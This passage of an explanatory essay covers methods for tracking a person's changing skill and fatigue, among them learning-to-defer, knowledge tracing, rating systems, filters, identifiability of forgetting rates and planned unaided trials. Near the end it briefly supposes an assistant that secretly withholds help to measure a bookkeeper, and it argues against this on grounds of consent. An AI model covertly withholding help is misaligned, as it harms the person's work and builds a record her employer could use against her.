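The same team also simulated radiologists tiring over a working week. Scores rose from 0.792 to about 0.837 in one group and from 0.774 to about 0.807 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a hospital should expect a smaller improvement.

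Both approaches need a training record of how people tire. The system in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) starts without one and learns as it works, while experts come and go and their strengths change. After each case, it receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. To learn about the others, it sometimes picks at random, half of the time at first and then less and less often. It gives more weight to results from options it rarely chooses.

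They prove that, under certain assumptions, the system's total extra loss compared with the best fixed strategy grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. The upper limit on the average extra loss per case therefore halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. The best fixed strategy is a modest standard when people's abilities change, although its rule can take the time into account.

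In the hardest test, the system sorted 100,000 news stories into four topics with three artificial experts, each perfect on two topics and guessing on the others. As the experts' strengths moved to different topics, the system kept sending stories to experts who mostly got them right. The paper gives exact figures for only one comparison with a rival method, and the experts in that test did not change. The system reached 65.2% accuracy, against 61.5% for a simple rule that picked an expert at random whenever the classifier was unsure. These experts used real people's labels, but with so much added noise that they were right less than half the time. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how well the system would adapt to a person who is getting tired. The system also learns slowly. At 40 accounts a day, the bookkeeper would need about ten years to produce 100,000 cases, and after the first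 10,000 the system would still be choosing at random a tenth of the time.

### Accuracy that only shows on deferred cases

A system can measure a person's accuracy only on the cases it hands over. In the example with 100 cases, it stops handing them over after the 25th. If the person's accuracy then returns to 78% after lunch, the system has no evidence of the change and keeps the remaining cases. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that rarely defers cannot detect a recovery, and they suggest handing over an occasional case to check for one.

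Such checks lose few correct answers but are slow to show whether the person has recovered. If the system hands over one in 20 of the last 75 cases, or about four, and the person has not recovered, the team loses about 0.2 correct answers. But it takes 50 or 60 answers to distinguish a person who is 78% accurate from one who is 66% accurate. Statistical filters for hidden skill can extract more from each answer by combining it with an expected pattern of change, but their estimates then depend on that pattern. The system also tends to hand over cases it is unsure about. If these are hard for people too, the person's score on them will be lower than it would be on the whole day's work.

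Zhang and colleagues' method avoids the problem in use because it needs only a count of cases. But that count would not reflect the effects of a bad night's sleep or a good lunch, and the simulated people in their tests never recover during a session.

In many jobs the correct answer also arrives late. Mou and colleagues found that delivering results only every tenth case lowered performance by at most 0.2 points, but a cancer a radiologist missed may not come to light for years. Signs of fatigue such as blink rate or reported sleepiness are available at once, but Taylor-Phillips and Stinton found very little research linking any of them to radiologists' errors.

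## Estimating a changing skill from a person's results

Counting right answers is a slow way to detect a change in ability. A system can manage with fewer answers if it starts from its previous estimate and allows for how skill may have changed since. Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023), in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, show that many methods of this kind share one structure, the state-space model. It has four parts:

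1. a hidden state, here the person's latent skill
2. a rule for how the state changes between results
3. an observation model, which gives the chance of each result at each level of skill
4. an update after every result

For the update, we first apply the change rule to the old estimate, which usually makes it less certain. Then we weigh each level of skill by how well it explains the new result:

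new estimate(x) ∝ predicted(x) × P(result | x)

Here x is a level of skill, and we rescale the answers so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In this structure, the future depends only on the present state, so the state has to include past skill as well as current skill to allow for quick relearning.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Tutoring software has long used a simple version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994. It treats a skill as either mastered or not, and has four parameters:

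- the prior, P: the chance that the learner has already mastered the skill
- the learning chance, l: the chance that someone without the skill acquires it after a question
- the slip chance, s: the chance that someone with the skill answers wrongly
- the guess chance, g: the chance that someone without the skill answers correctly

After a right answer, the probability of mastery becomes:

P(mastered | right) = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

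After a wrong answer it becomes:

P(mastered | wrong) = Ps / [Ps + (1 − P)(1 − g)]

The learner may also have learned something from the question, so we then add l times the remaining probability of non-mastery.

For example, a trainee bookkeeper is learning to convert foreign-currency entries. The prior probability that she has the skill is 0.4, the slip chance is 0.1, the guess chance is 0.2 and the learning chance is 0.15. If she converts one entry correctly, either she has the skill (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) or she guessed (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12), so the estimate rises to 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. Adding the chance that she has since learned the skill raises it to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.79. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.08, or 0.22 after learning.

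The 0.79 is the probability that she has mastered the skill, not the share of entries she would get right. The estimate of her capability is her chance of converting the next entry correctly, which is 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.2, or about 0.75.

Researchers estimate the parameters from records of many learners, and sometimes several sets of values fit the same answers equally well. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) provides software that reports a range of plausible values for each parameter, while most earlier packages gave a single best guess.

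### When the answer comes with help

Now suppose an AI assistant shows the trainee its conversion before she answers. Someone without the skill can accept the suggestion, so the guess chance rises to about the assistant's accuracy, say 0.9. Someone with the skill slips less often, say 5% of the time. The probability that she has the skill and answers correctly is now 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, and the probability that she lacks it and answers correctly is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Before accounting for learning, the estimate that she has the skill rises only from 0.40 to 0.41, because almost anyone would have got this entry right.

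If the system has no record that she had help, it will use the old chance of guessing correctly and raise the estimate to 0.75. After three right answers with help, ignoring any learning, it would put the probability of mastery at 0.98 when it should be 0.44. An assistant therefore has to record its own contribution to each result, including whether it showed a suggestion and whether the person had answered before it appeared.

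Some tutoring platforms keep such records. The data set in *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) marks when a student opened a hint or revealed the solution, and it scores a right answer after a reveal as 0. This scoring avoids inflating the estimate, but a model that treats the 0 as an ordinary wrong answer would lower the trainee's estimate from 0.40 to 0.08. A drop that large makes sense only if people reveal solutions mainly when they are stuck.

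Help can also change how much people learn. Pradhan and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Beck and others found that help from a reading tutor affected guessing and also increased the learning rate. Their model therefore included separate effects of help on guessing and learning.

Work done with an assistant can still provide strong evidence of a person's skill when the assistant is wrong. If people with the skill catch a wrong suggestion 70% of the time and people without it only 5% of the time, one catch raises the estimated probability that a person has the skill from 0.40 to 0.90. To use this evidence, the assistant must keep a record of its original suggestion and later receive confirmation that it was wrong.

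A cruder approach is to give some kinds of evidence less weight. *DrawOffer* (Xu, Bian and Yuan, 2026) describes a career-support assistant that estimates a job seeker's abilities. The assistant gives answers in real interviews full weight, answers in mock interviews a weight of 0.8 and self-reports a weight of 0.3. The researchers chose these weights by judgment, and the system's predictions improved when they made the weights equal. The test used fictional job seekers, but it suggests that developers should measure how each kind of help or setting affects results instead of guessing the weights.

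### When a mastered skill disappears

The original version of knowledge tracing doesn't allow for forgetting, so its estimate falls too slowly after a sudden loss of skill. If the trainee gives ten right answers in a row without help, her estimated probability of mastery rises to within one ten-millionth of 1. If she then hurts her wrist, or her firm changes the currency form, and she starts getting everything wrong, it takes nine wrong answers in a row to bring the estimate below 0.5.

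Even a small chance of forgetting changes the estimate considerably. With a 2% chance of losing the skill after each question, the estimate can't rise above about 0.98, and two wrong answers in a row bring it below 0.5. The disadvantage is false alarms, because a person who still has the skill but slips on one answer in ten will make two slips in a row about once every hundred answers.

### Ratings that drift

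Most skills are a matter of degree, and rating systems for games represent them with a number. Arpad Elo's system for chess, from 1959, is the best known:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A player rated 1500 has an expected result of 0.24 against one rated 1700, so with K set to 20, a win adds about 15 points and a loss subtracts about 5. In education, a question can replace the opponent, and a correct answer counts as a win for the learner.

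An Elo rating has no margin of error. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls this the system's fundamental weakness. His earlier Glicko system gives each player a rating deviation, RD, which shrinks with each result and grows during a break:

new RD = √(RD² + c²t)

Here t is the number of rating periods since the player last competed, and c sets how fast uncertainty grows. Suppose an established player has an RD of 50, and we choose c so that the RD would return to 350, the value for a newcomer, after 100 idle periods. After ten idle periods, the RD is 120. The 95% interval for the player's true strength has widened from ±98 points to ±236, and the next result will move the rating much further than usual.

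A system that treats skill as fixed goes wrong in the same way that knowledge tracing did above. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) explains that the estimate eventually becomes so certain that new results can hardly move it. The paper also compares two ways to allow for change. Glicko adds uncertainty in proportion to elapsed time, whereas the programming contest sites Codeforces and TopCoder add it only when a person competes. Under the contest sites' rule, the estimate of the bookkeeper's skill would be as certain after three weeks of leave as it was before.

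In all these systems the drift has no direction, so time away makes a rating less certain but doesn't lower it. In Xu and colleagues' model, the estimate instead returns gradually toward a baseline when a person provides no new evidence.

To handle sudden changes in skill, Glickman's second system, Glicko-2, adds a measure of how erratic a player's results are. When a player repeatedly does much better or worse than their rating implies, the uncertainty increases and the rating moves in larger steps. The steps shrink again once the results become consistent. This method works without information about what caused the change, but it takes several surprising results.

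Later results can also correct earlier estimates. In *TrueSkill Through Time*, Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2008) used about 3.5 million games to rate chess players from 1850 to 2006, basing each year's ratings on both earlier and later games. Statisticians call this smoothing, and they call estimation from past results alone filtering. Bobby Fischer played no recorded games between 1972 and 1992, and his rating became very uncertain during that gap. The drift that fitted the data best was 60 points a year. With that drift, 20 idle years add about 268 points of uncertainty if we use only earlier results. If we knew his skill exactly at both ends of the gap, the uncertainty would peak at about 134 points midway.

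An assistant deciding whether to help now can only use filtering. Smoothing is better for questions about the past, such as whether the bookkeeper's accuracy began to fall before or after her firm changed its software.

Ratings from head-to-head games are also limited because they are relative. If two equal players improve by the same amount and play only each other, their ratings will not show the improvement. Tests that use questions of known difficulty avoid this problem.

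### Reacting late or chasing noise

Szczecinski and Tihon (2021), in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating*, show that Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill are all special cases of an approximate Kalman filter. Engineers use Kalman filters to track moving objects, such as aircraft, from noisy measurements. For a single skill, the filter works like this:

G = U / (U + R)

new estimate = old estimate + G × (score − old estimate)

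U is the variance of the estimate just before the new score, and R is the variance that luck adds to the score. The gain, G, is therefore close to 1 when we know little about the person and close to 0 when we can learn little from a single score. Each score reduces U, and the assumed drift increases it again before the next score.

At 40 accounts a day and 70% accuracy, chance alone gives the bookkeeper's daily score a standard deviation of about 7.2 percentage points. The table compares two assumed rates of drift in her skill, once the gain has settled.

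| | Slow filter | Fast filter |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed drift per day | 0.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Gain | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Average estimate 5 days after a drop from 70% to 60% | 67.7% | 61.7% |
| Days to register half of the drop | 14 | 2 |
| Typical error from luck when nothing has changed | 1.2 points | 3.0 points |

Choosing between a fast and a slow filter is like choosing between a short and a long running average. If she scored 80% one day by chance, the fast filter would raise the estimate of her skill by 3 points and the slow filter would raise it by half a point.

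After a break, both filters give more weight to new results. If we assume drift continues through 15 working days of leave, the gain on her first day back is 0.08 for the slow filter and 0.7 for the fast one.

How much drift to assume depends on the data. Dangauthier and colleagues found that their chess model fit best with an intermediate rate of drift, rather than with skill held constant for life or each year treated separately. In contrast, *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) reports that a fixed correction for each test question ranked answers better than a drifting one in all 20 comparisons. The paper estimates that following even moderate drift would take around 100,000 answers per question. Nobody will collect that many results from one bookkeeper, although people probably change faster than test questions do.

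The standard Kalman filter also assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve. A daily score out of 40 roughly fits this assumption, but a single right or wrong answer does not, so *Time-varying Learning and Content Analytics via Sparse Factor Analysis* (2013) replaces the exact update with an approximation. Another system for students, *T-SKIRT* (2017), handles drift by giving older answers less weight.

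These refinements improve slightly on Elo. Duffield and colleagues compared several methods on a year of matches not used to fit them. In women's tennis, Elo and the Kalman filter were practically equal. In chess, the typical probability assigned to the actual result was 36.8% with Elo and 37.8% with the Kalman filter. In English football, modeling goals instead of wins, draws and losses helped about as much. It also let them estimate attack and defense separately, which showed that Tottenham's decline in 2022 came mainly from a weaker defense. More detailed records of the bookkeeper's work could similarly show which part of her skill had changed.

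### Separating judgment from execution

A person can fail because they chose the wrong action or because they carried out the right one badly. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, estimate decision-making and execution skill together using Monte Carlo Skill Estimation. They tested it on simulated darts, giving it the point where each dart landed but not the point the player aimed at.

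The method is a particle filter, which represents an uncertain estimate by a large number of specific guesses, called particles. Each particle here combines a guess about how widely the player's throws scatter with a guess about how well they choose targets. For the choice of target, the researchers use the Boltzmann model of imperfect choice. The filter starts with 1,000 random particles and repeats these steps:

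1. After a throw, it multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that a player of that kind would have hit that spot.
2. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it draws a new set. Nine in ten are copies of old particles, with heavier ones more likely to be copied, and the rest are new random guesses.
3. It changes each particle slightly at random, since the player's skill may have changed.

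The estimate is the weighted average of the particles. One stray dart could result from a shaky hand or a bad choice of target. Over many throws the two look different, because a player with good judgment but a shaky hand scatters darts around sensible targets, while a precise player with poor judgment hits bad targets accurately.

Nieves-Rivera and Archibald compared their filter with an older method that assumes constant skill and equal scatter in every direction. They measured error with the Jeffreys divergence, which is 0 when the estimated pattern of scatter matches the true one. After 100 throws by players with constant skill, the new filter's average error was between 1 and 2, compared with about 9 to 15 for the older method. Most of this gain came from players whose throws scattered unevenly. The two methods did about equally well on the 14% of players whose scatter was roughly even.

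In other tests, the players' skill changed. Some went from a spread of about 10 millimeters to about 140, or the reverse, in a single throw. The older method never fully recovered, but the new filter's error rose briefly and then fell again. The random new particles probably help here, because some will happen to match the new skill.

Surprisingly, the filter was less accurate when the same change happened gradually over the 100 throws. Its average error passed 5 and was still rising at the end, though the older method did worse. Increasing the random change in step 3 made little difference. This may be because the random changes don't favor either direction, so the filter's estimate always lags somewhat behind the skill of a player who gets steadily worse.

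The researchers also applied the method to six baseball pitchers from 2021, three who gave up few walks and three who gave up many. They estimated that a pitch aimed at the middle of the strike zone would hit the zone 90% to 98% of the time for the first group, and 63%, 90% and 95% of the time for the three pitchers in the second. This is weak support for the method, since the groups overlap and nobody knows the pitchers' true scatter.

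The filter's estimates could also be misleading after an injury to a real person. Each simulated player knew their own spread exactly and aimed accordingly, but a real player with a newly injured wrist may keep aiming at a small, valuable target that only a steady hand can hit. The estimates would then show a decline in the player's judgment as well as their aim. In a sense their judgment has declined, but they may need only to learn how much their throw has changed.

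### Neural knowledge tracing

Since 2015, many researchers have replaced these hand-built models with neural networks. The original system, deep knowledge tracing, is a recurrent network that reads a student's questions and answers in order and predicts whether the student will get the next question right. Many newer networks use attention, a technique for picking out the most relevant past answers.

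Researchers usually compare these models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. Xu and colleagues tested several methods on three educational data sets:

| Method | ASSISTments | EdNet | Junyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 0.717 | 0.673 | 0.787 |
| Ability compared with each question's difficulty | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.777 |
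| Drifting ability, with each question's difficulty | 0.768 | 0.758 | 0.790 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.751 | 0.703 | 0.796 |

The network beat Bayesian knowledge tracing on all three, but on two of them it lost to much simpler models that accounted for the difficulty of each question. The network used skill labels, which don't distinguish an easy question from a hard one on the same skill. *Back to the Basics* had already reported in 2016 that simple models of this kind outperformed neural networks. Pradhan and colleagues report that neural networks' lead over Bayesian knowledge tracing narrows on several data sets when Bayesian knowledge tracing includes forgetting.

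Newer networks have improved on the original, deep knowledge tracing, but not on every data set. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing*, found that an attention-based network called simpleKT scored 0.801 on one large data set, against 0.766 for deep knowledge tracing. On another, deep knowledge tracing scored 0.727 and AKT, a well-known attention model, scored 0.726.

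Such averages don't show where the gains occur. Jiang and colleagues added a neural correction to a simple statistical predictor. On the first data set, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points where the simple predictor was most certain, but by 8.9 points where it was least certain. About three quarters of the answers were in the least certain group. An assistant needs good predictions most in these uncertain cases, because it can't tell whether the person will manage alone.

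Neural networks predict better, but people can't easily see what their estimates mean. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a teacher can check by hand why the trainee's estimate went from 0.40 to 0.79. A network's internal numbers can't be interpreted this way. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that deep knowledge tracing sometimes lowers its estimate of a skill after the student answers correctly. The lower estimate may be justified, since a slow success on an easy question might be a bad sign, but nobody can tell from the network's output whether it is.

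Hooshyar and colleagues built a network that includes explicit rules about mastery, for example that repeated wrong answers indicate a missing skill. On sixth-grade students' mathematics work, it reached an AUC of up to 0.90, as much as 13% better than the versions without rules, and its estimates moved in the wrong direction less often. If other data sets give similar results, the trade-off between accuracy and clarity may be smaller than it seemed. Earlier, in 2025, the same group had tested an open-source large language model for tracking students' knowledge. Even after extra training, it predicted less well than deep knowledge tracing and gave unstable estimates, though stronger models may do better.

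How a neural network responds to a sudden change depends on what it learned from its training data. It has no drift setting that an operator could raise after an injury. The recurrent network that Mou and colleagues used to track fatigue adapted slightly to an unexpected drop in accuracy when it received recent results.

Xu and colleagues also tested the models after breaks in practice, by separately scoring their predictions on skills that the student had not used for at least a day. On Junyi, where the network had led overall, it scored 0.750 on these questions, compared with 0.766 for a simpler model that let its skill estimate drift and used the average difficulty of each skill. On EdNet the network stayed ahead, by 0.619 to 0.609. Removing the drift lowered the simpler model's scores by less than 0.01 on both datasets, so most of its performance did not depend on drift.

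### When the cause is on record

All of these methods infer a change from results alone, which takes time. The assistant could often find out sooner from other sources, such as a log entry for an update to the accounting program or a person's report that they have broken their wrist.

A Kalman filter can use this information without any new equations. The slow filter in the table has a gain of 0.05. On the day the firm installs a new accounting program, we raise the uncertainty of its estimate of the bookkeeper's accuracy to 10 points and leave the estimate itself at 70%. The gain rises to 0.66 for that day's score and then declines. If the new program has cut her accuracy to 60%, the average estimate after three days is 61.5%, compared with 68.6% without the adjustment. If the program has made no difference, the adjustment makes the estimates noisier for a few days.

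The same adjustment works in the other methods. In Glicko, we can raise the rating deviation, and in a particle filter, we can add more random particles. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, we can move the probability of mastery back toward the prior. If a change clearly affects only one skill, such as an injury that doesn't affect a person's judgment, we should widen only the estimate of that skill.

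Until new results arrive, the assistant knows little about the person's present skill, and it shouldn't treat this lack of evidence as a sign of low skill. Xu and colleagues' system distinguishes low ability from insufficient evidence. It can require a minimum number of direct answers, some of them recent, before it judges ability. When the researchers let it rely on statistical confidence alone, the precision of its warnings about users' weaknesses fell from 0.93 to 0.73.

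## Why ordinary usage records do not reveal how fast people forget

If an assistant had an accurate estimate of how fast the bookkeeper forgets, it could predict how accurately she will reconcile accounts after three weeks of leave. It might try to estimate this rate by fitting a model that includes forgetting to her work records. The fit will always produce a number, but that number is a reliable measure of forgetting only if the rate is identifiable, meaning that the available data could in principle determine it uniquely. Ordinary records rarely make the rate identifiable, even when the model predicts her answers well.

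### Different parameters, same predictions

Beck and Chang raised the problem for Bayesian knowledge tracing in 2007, when they noticed that very different parameter values could predict the same average results. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, explains why. If we average the model over many learners, the share who answer correctly after j earlier questions is:

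share correct = 1 − s − A × (1 − l)^j, with A = (1 − s − g)(1 − P)

As before, s, l, g and P are the slip, learning, guess and prior chances. Since g and P appear only inside A, all pairs of g and P that give the same A produce the same curve. With s = 0.05 and A = 0.416, 53% of learners get the first question right. It could be that 56% have the skill and the rest never guess correctly, or that 8% have it and the rest guess correctly half the time.

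Individual records remove this ambiguity. If nobody guesses correctly, a learner who gets the first question right must have the skill and will get the next one right 95% of the time. If guessing is common, that learner probably guessed, and the chance of a second correct answer is only 56%, ignoring any learning in between. *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) showed that the model is identifiable under mild conditions.

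They also described a problem that does occur, which they call semantic model degeneracy. The best-fitting parameters can contradict their intended meaning, for instance when people learn in a different way from the one the model assumes. If the best fit has a guess chance of 0.6 and a slip chance of 0.5, a right answer lowers the estimated probability of mastery from 0.40 to 0.36.

Pradhan and colleagues' software prevents this by capping the guess and slip chances at 0.5, but a plausible estimate can still be wrong. In their worked example, 100 simulated students had a 0.01 chance of forgetting the skill after each question. The fitted model had the same structure as the one that produced the answers, yet its estimate of the chance of forgetting was 0.022, more than twice the true value. Its other estimates were all within 30% of the truth. This was a single simulated data set, so the error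 may be partly luck.

### What the practice schedule must contain

Kostanian and Beklaryan worked out when data can determine the parameters of their practice-and-decay equation. They proved that it is possible for two skills if the schedule includes:

- a period of rest from both skills
- a period of practicing only one skill, in varying amounts
- a similar period for the other skill

Rest is necessary because practice hides forgetting. A person with a practice gain of 0.3 and a forgetting rate of 0.1 settles at a skill of 0.75, and so does a person with 0.6 and 0.2. When both stop practicing, the second person's skill falls twice as fast. The forgetting rate then follows directly from the decline:

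Λ = ln(skill before / skill after) / length of rest

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 in three weeks gives a Λ of about 0.1 a week.

Practicing one skill at a time shows how much that practice builds the other skill. If the bookkeeper always reconciles bank accounts and suppliers' statements on the same days, we can't tell which work maintains which skill. The amount of practice also has to vary, because extra practice has diminishing returns. If an hour a day produces a gain of 0.3, a second hour might raise the gain to 0.45 or add nothing, and we can find out only by changing the hours.

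The formulas recovered every parameter for two skills, to within the computer's rounding error, from data simulated under such a schedule. The researchers have no such proof for five skills, but a trained model correctly recovered which skills helped build which others.

These formulas assume we can observe skill directly. When the researchers added errors of 0.01 to the observed skill, the recovered parameters were off by 18%, and with errors of 0.05 they were off by a factor of more than 30. Chance alone makes the bookkeeper's daily score vary by about 0.07, so even with an ideal schedule an assistant would have to average the scores over many days.

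### A forgetting rate that measured difficulty

Kostanian and Beklaryan then fitted their model to the answers of 25,000 learners on 39 topics from Junyi, one of the data sets used above to compare knowledge-tracing models. The fitted forgetting rates had a correlation of 0.83 with the difficulty of the topics, measured by the share of wrong answers. It would be natural to conclude that people forget hard topics faster. Four checks showed that the correlation was no evidence of this:

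1. **Shuffling.** The researchers put each learner's answers in random order, which should destroy any trace of forgetting. In the run they checked, the correlation barely moved, from 0.845 to 0.829.
2. **A simpler model.** They fitted standard knowledge tracing, which has no forgetting rate. Its slip chance had a correlation of 0.795 with difficulty.
3. **Real time.** They replaced the count of questions with the time that had actually passed, and compared the fitted rates with how much accuracy on each topic fell after longer gaps. This correlation was only 0.49, while the one with difficulty was still 0.79.
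4. **Real time removed.** Without the actual times, the correlation with measured forgetting was 0.504, so the times had added nothing.

The model also predicted equally well when all 39 topics shared one forgetting rate.

In the most convincing test, the researchers kept the real practice schedule but simulated the answers of learners who forgot every topic at the same rate. The fitted forgetting rates still correlated with difficulty at 0.72. When the true rates varied independently of difficulty, the fitted rates correlated with difficulty at 0.69 and with the true rates at just 0.18. The schedule and the model alone therefore produce most of the original 0.83 correlation, though the researchers could not explain the rest.

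Under steady practice, skill settles at a lower level when the forgetting rate Λ is higher. If learners do badly on a topic only because its questions are hard, the model can therefore match their scores equally well by raising Λ or by rating the questions as harder. Data from steady practice can't distinguish between these explanations.

The Junyi records contain signs of forgetting. Accuracy, adjusted for topic, was 75.1% when learners returned within an hour and 58.9% after more than 30 days. People who stay away for a month may also differ from those who practice daily. But only 2.4% of answers came after a gap of a day or more, so those answers had little influence on the fit. More records with the same mix of gaps would not change this. Short gaps are normal in this field, and *How deep is knowledge tracing?* (2016) explains that standard knowledge tracing leaves out forgetting because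 researchers typically use it for practice over brief intervals.

Planning when people practice and rest makes forgetting rates easier to estimate, but doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. Kostanian and Beklaryan simulated 5,000 learners with planned rests and isolated practice. In their first attempt, forgetting affected the answers so little that the model could not recover the rates. They then chose settings that made forgetting easier to see. The fitted rates had a correlation of 0.40 with the true ones after they adjusted for difficulty, compared with 0.03 when they shuffled the answers. But the fitted rates ranged only from 0.044 to 0.073, while the true ones ranged from 0.01 to 0.2. An assistant using the fitted rates might rank some skills correctly by how fast they fade, but would badly misjudge when each one needs practice.

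Kadir (2026), in *FRAC-BKT Under Mechanism Scrutiny*, tested a different description of memory. His model adds a term to knowledge tracing that uses the last ten changes in a learner's estimated mastery, so two people with equal mastery now but different histories can get different predictions. He fitted the model with and without this term to 676,848 answers from 1,694 learners. The term should help most after a long break. But after gaps of 14 days or more, the model had an AUC of 0.567 with the term and 0.576 without it, and it did better without the term in all five training runs. We can conclude little about human memory from this result, since another formula might work, but it shows why a parameter's name is not evidence of what it measures. Čechák and Pelánek give a similar warning about another family of student models in *Better Model, Worse Predictions*. They use simulated data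 to show that choosing the model that predicts best and then interpreting its parameters as evidence of learning can be misleading.

### When people choose which results the assistant sees

An assistant's records can also overstate what people can do alone, because people ask for help with what they find hard. Suppose 60 of every 100 accounts are easy for the bookkeeper and 40 are hard. Alone, she would get 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, or 70% overall. She does all the easy ones herself but asks for help with 30 of the hard ones. Of the 70 accounts she does alone, she gets 58 right, or 83%.

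Now suppose she comes back from leave and can do only 15% of the hard accounts, so her true unaided accuracy across all accounts is 60%. She notices she is struggling and asks for help with all 40 hard accounts. Her unaided record now contains only easy accounts and rises to 90%, so an assistant that relied on it would conclude that she had improved.

Adjusting for the type of account would help if the assistant knew which types were hard for her. But if she also asks for help with the hardest cases within each type, some of the bias will remain. Her habits in asking for help may change for other reasons too. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), people could buy hints on logic puzzles. Those who paid less per hint asked for 6.7 on average, compared with 3.3 among those who paid more. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real,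 a price change alone would alter which results count as unaided.

Measuring people's performance while help is available is no substitute for measuring it without help. Wu and colleagues measured how fast people placed objects correctly while help was available, then used that speed to predict how fast they would be after the help was removed. The predictions were 0.22 objects a minute too high for people who had used the help and 0.15 too low for those who had not.

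Unaided results can also mislead when the cases change. A 2025 study of colonoscopies done without AI found that experienced doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of them before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics object that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection rates, so the drop is weaker evidence of lost skill than it first appears.

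A person who uses the assistant for everything produces no unaided results, so the assistant can only let its uncertainty grow. After a working year of 250 days, the slow filter described earlier would add about 6 percentage points of uncertainty and the fast one about 41, and the person's records could not show which was more realistic.

How people ask for help may offer clues. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a player of the board game Othello who asked the assistant "Where?!" and then typed "now?" four times. Every message was a request for the answer, which suggests that the player was not practicing much. But the researchers could relate such behavior to unassisted play only because they had also watched people play without the assistant.

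### Planned unaided trials

The most direct remedy is to have people do some tasks, chosen in advance, without the assistant. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews the evidence and finds no study of general-purpose assistants that links people's usage records to their own later results without AI at any meaningful scale. She proposes collecting both, with consent, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation. Some fields already hold suitable tests. For instance, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) relates several years of practice records to performance in evaluations that prohibit AI.

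For the bookkeeper, the assistant could pick one account in ten at random and give no help on it. Because she doesn't choose these accounts, hard ones should appear among them about as often as in her work overall. Four trials a day would give 80 results after four weeks, enough to estimate her unaided accuracy with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

Estimating her forgetting rate takes more trials, because some must come before a break and some after. Suppose her accuracy drops from 70% to 60% during leave, and she does 40 accounts alone just before it and 40 just after. By chance, the measured change could easily be anything from an 11-point rise to a 31-point fall. With 200 accounts on each side, the range narrows to a fall of between 1 and 19 points. But 200 accounts are a week's work, and she would be relearning throughout the week after her leave. A more realistic plan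 would combine shorter trials from many people and several breaks. Pradhan and colleagues' software supports this by moving a person's estimate toward the group average when that person has few results, though this could hide someone who forgets unusually fast.

The trials also lead to more mistakes. The bookkeeper is 25 points less accurate without the assistant, so four unaided accounts a day mean about one extra mistake. The 400 accounts around her leave would add more than 100. The assistant could avoid many of these mistakes by showing its suggestion after she has committed to an answer, though this would take some extra time. But she might take less care if she knew a check was coming, and her score would then understate what she can do. Where a mistake could injure someone, simulators or old cases with known answers are safer.

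A low score on a surprise trial, like a low score from a tired person, may reflect unwillingness as well as inability. In an experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants had an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems, with no payment for right answers.

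Consent matters more at work than in a short experiment, because the person is answerable for the results. An assistant that secretly withheld help would make the bookkeeper's work worse without giving her a chance to allow more time or warn her manager. It would also create a record of her weaknesses that her employer could use against her. Kadir warns that presenting a model's internal parameters as traits of a learner could lead to inappropriate support or surveillance, and he wants learners to be able to contest decisions based on those parameters.

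Asking for consent need not spoil the measurement, because the bookkeeper could agree to the share of accounts, the dates and who may see the results without knowing which accounts the assistant will choose. If only confident people agree, their results will be weak evidence about everyone else, so the assistant should not assume that someone who refuses forgets at the same rate as those who took part.

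## Telling a loss of ability from a change of goals

Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. The economist Amartya Sen, who founded the capability approach to welfare, uses this contrast to explain why we can't tell what people are able to do from what they do. An assistant faces the same problem. Suppose the bookkeeper starts passing foreign-currency accounts to a colleague. She may have lost the skill, or she may have decided that the work isn't worth her time. Her records could look identical either way, but she would want help if she had lost the skill and might resent it if she had chosen to give up the work.

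### Why behavior alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. A reward function describes how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner turns the reward function into behavior, and it includes all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness:

behavior = planner(reward)

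An observer sees only the left-hand side. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible reward function is compatible with every possible behavior, because there is always some planner that connects the two. The bookkeeper's 70% accuracy, for example, fits all of these explanations:

- She wants correct accounts and makes mistakes.
- She wants exactly the accounts she produces, mistakes included, and always gets what she wants.
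- She wants incorrect accounts and is so bad at producing them that most turn out right.
- She wants nothing and acts out of habit.

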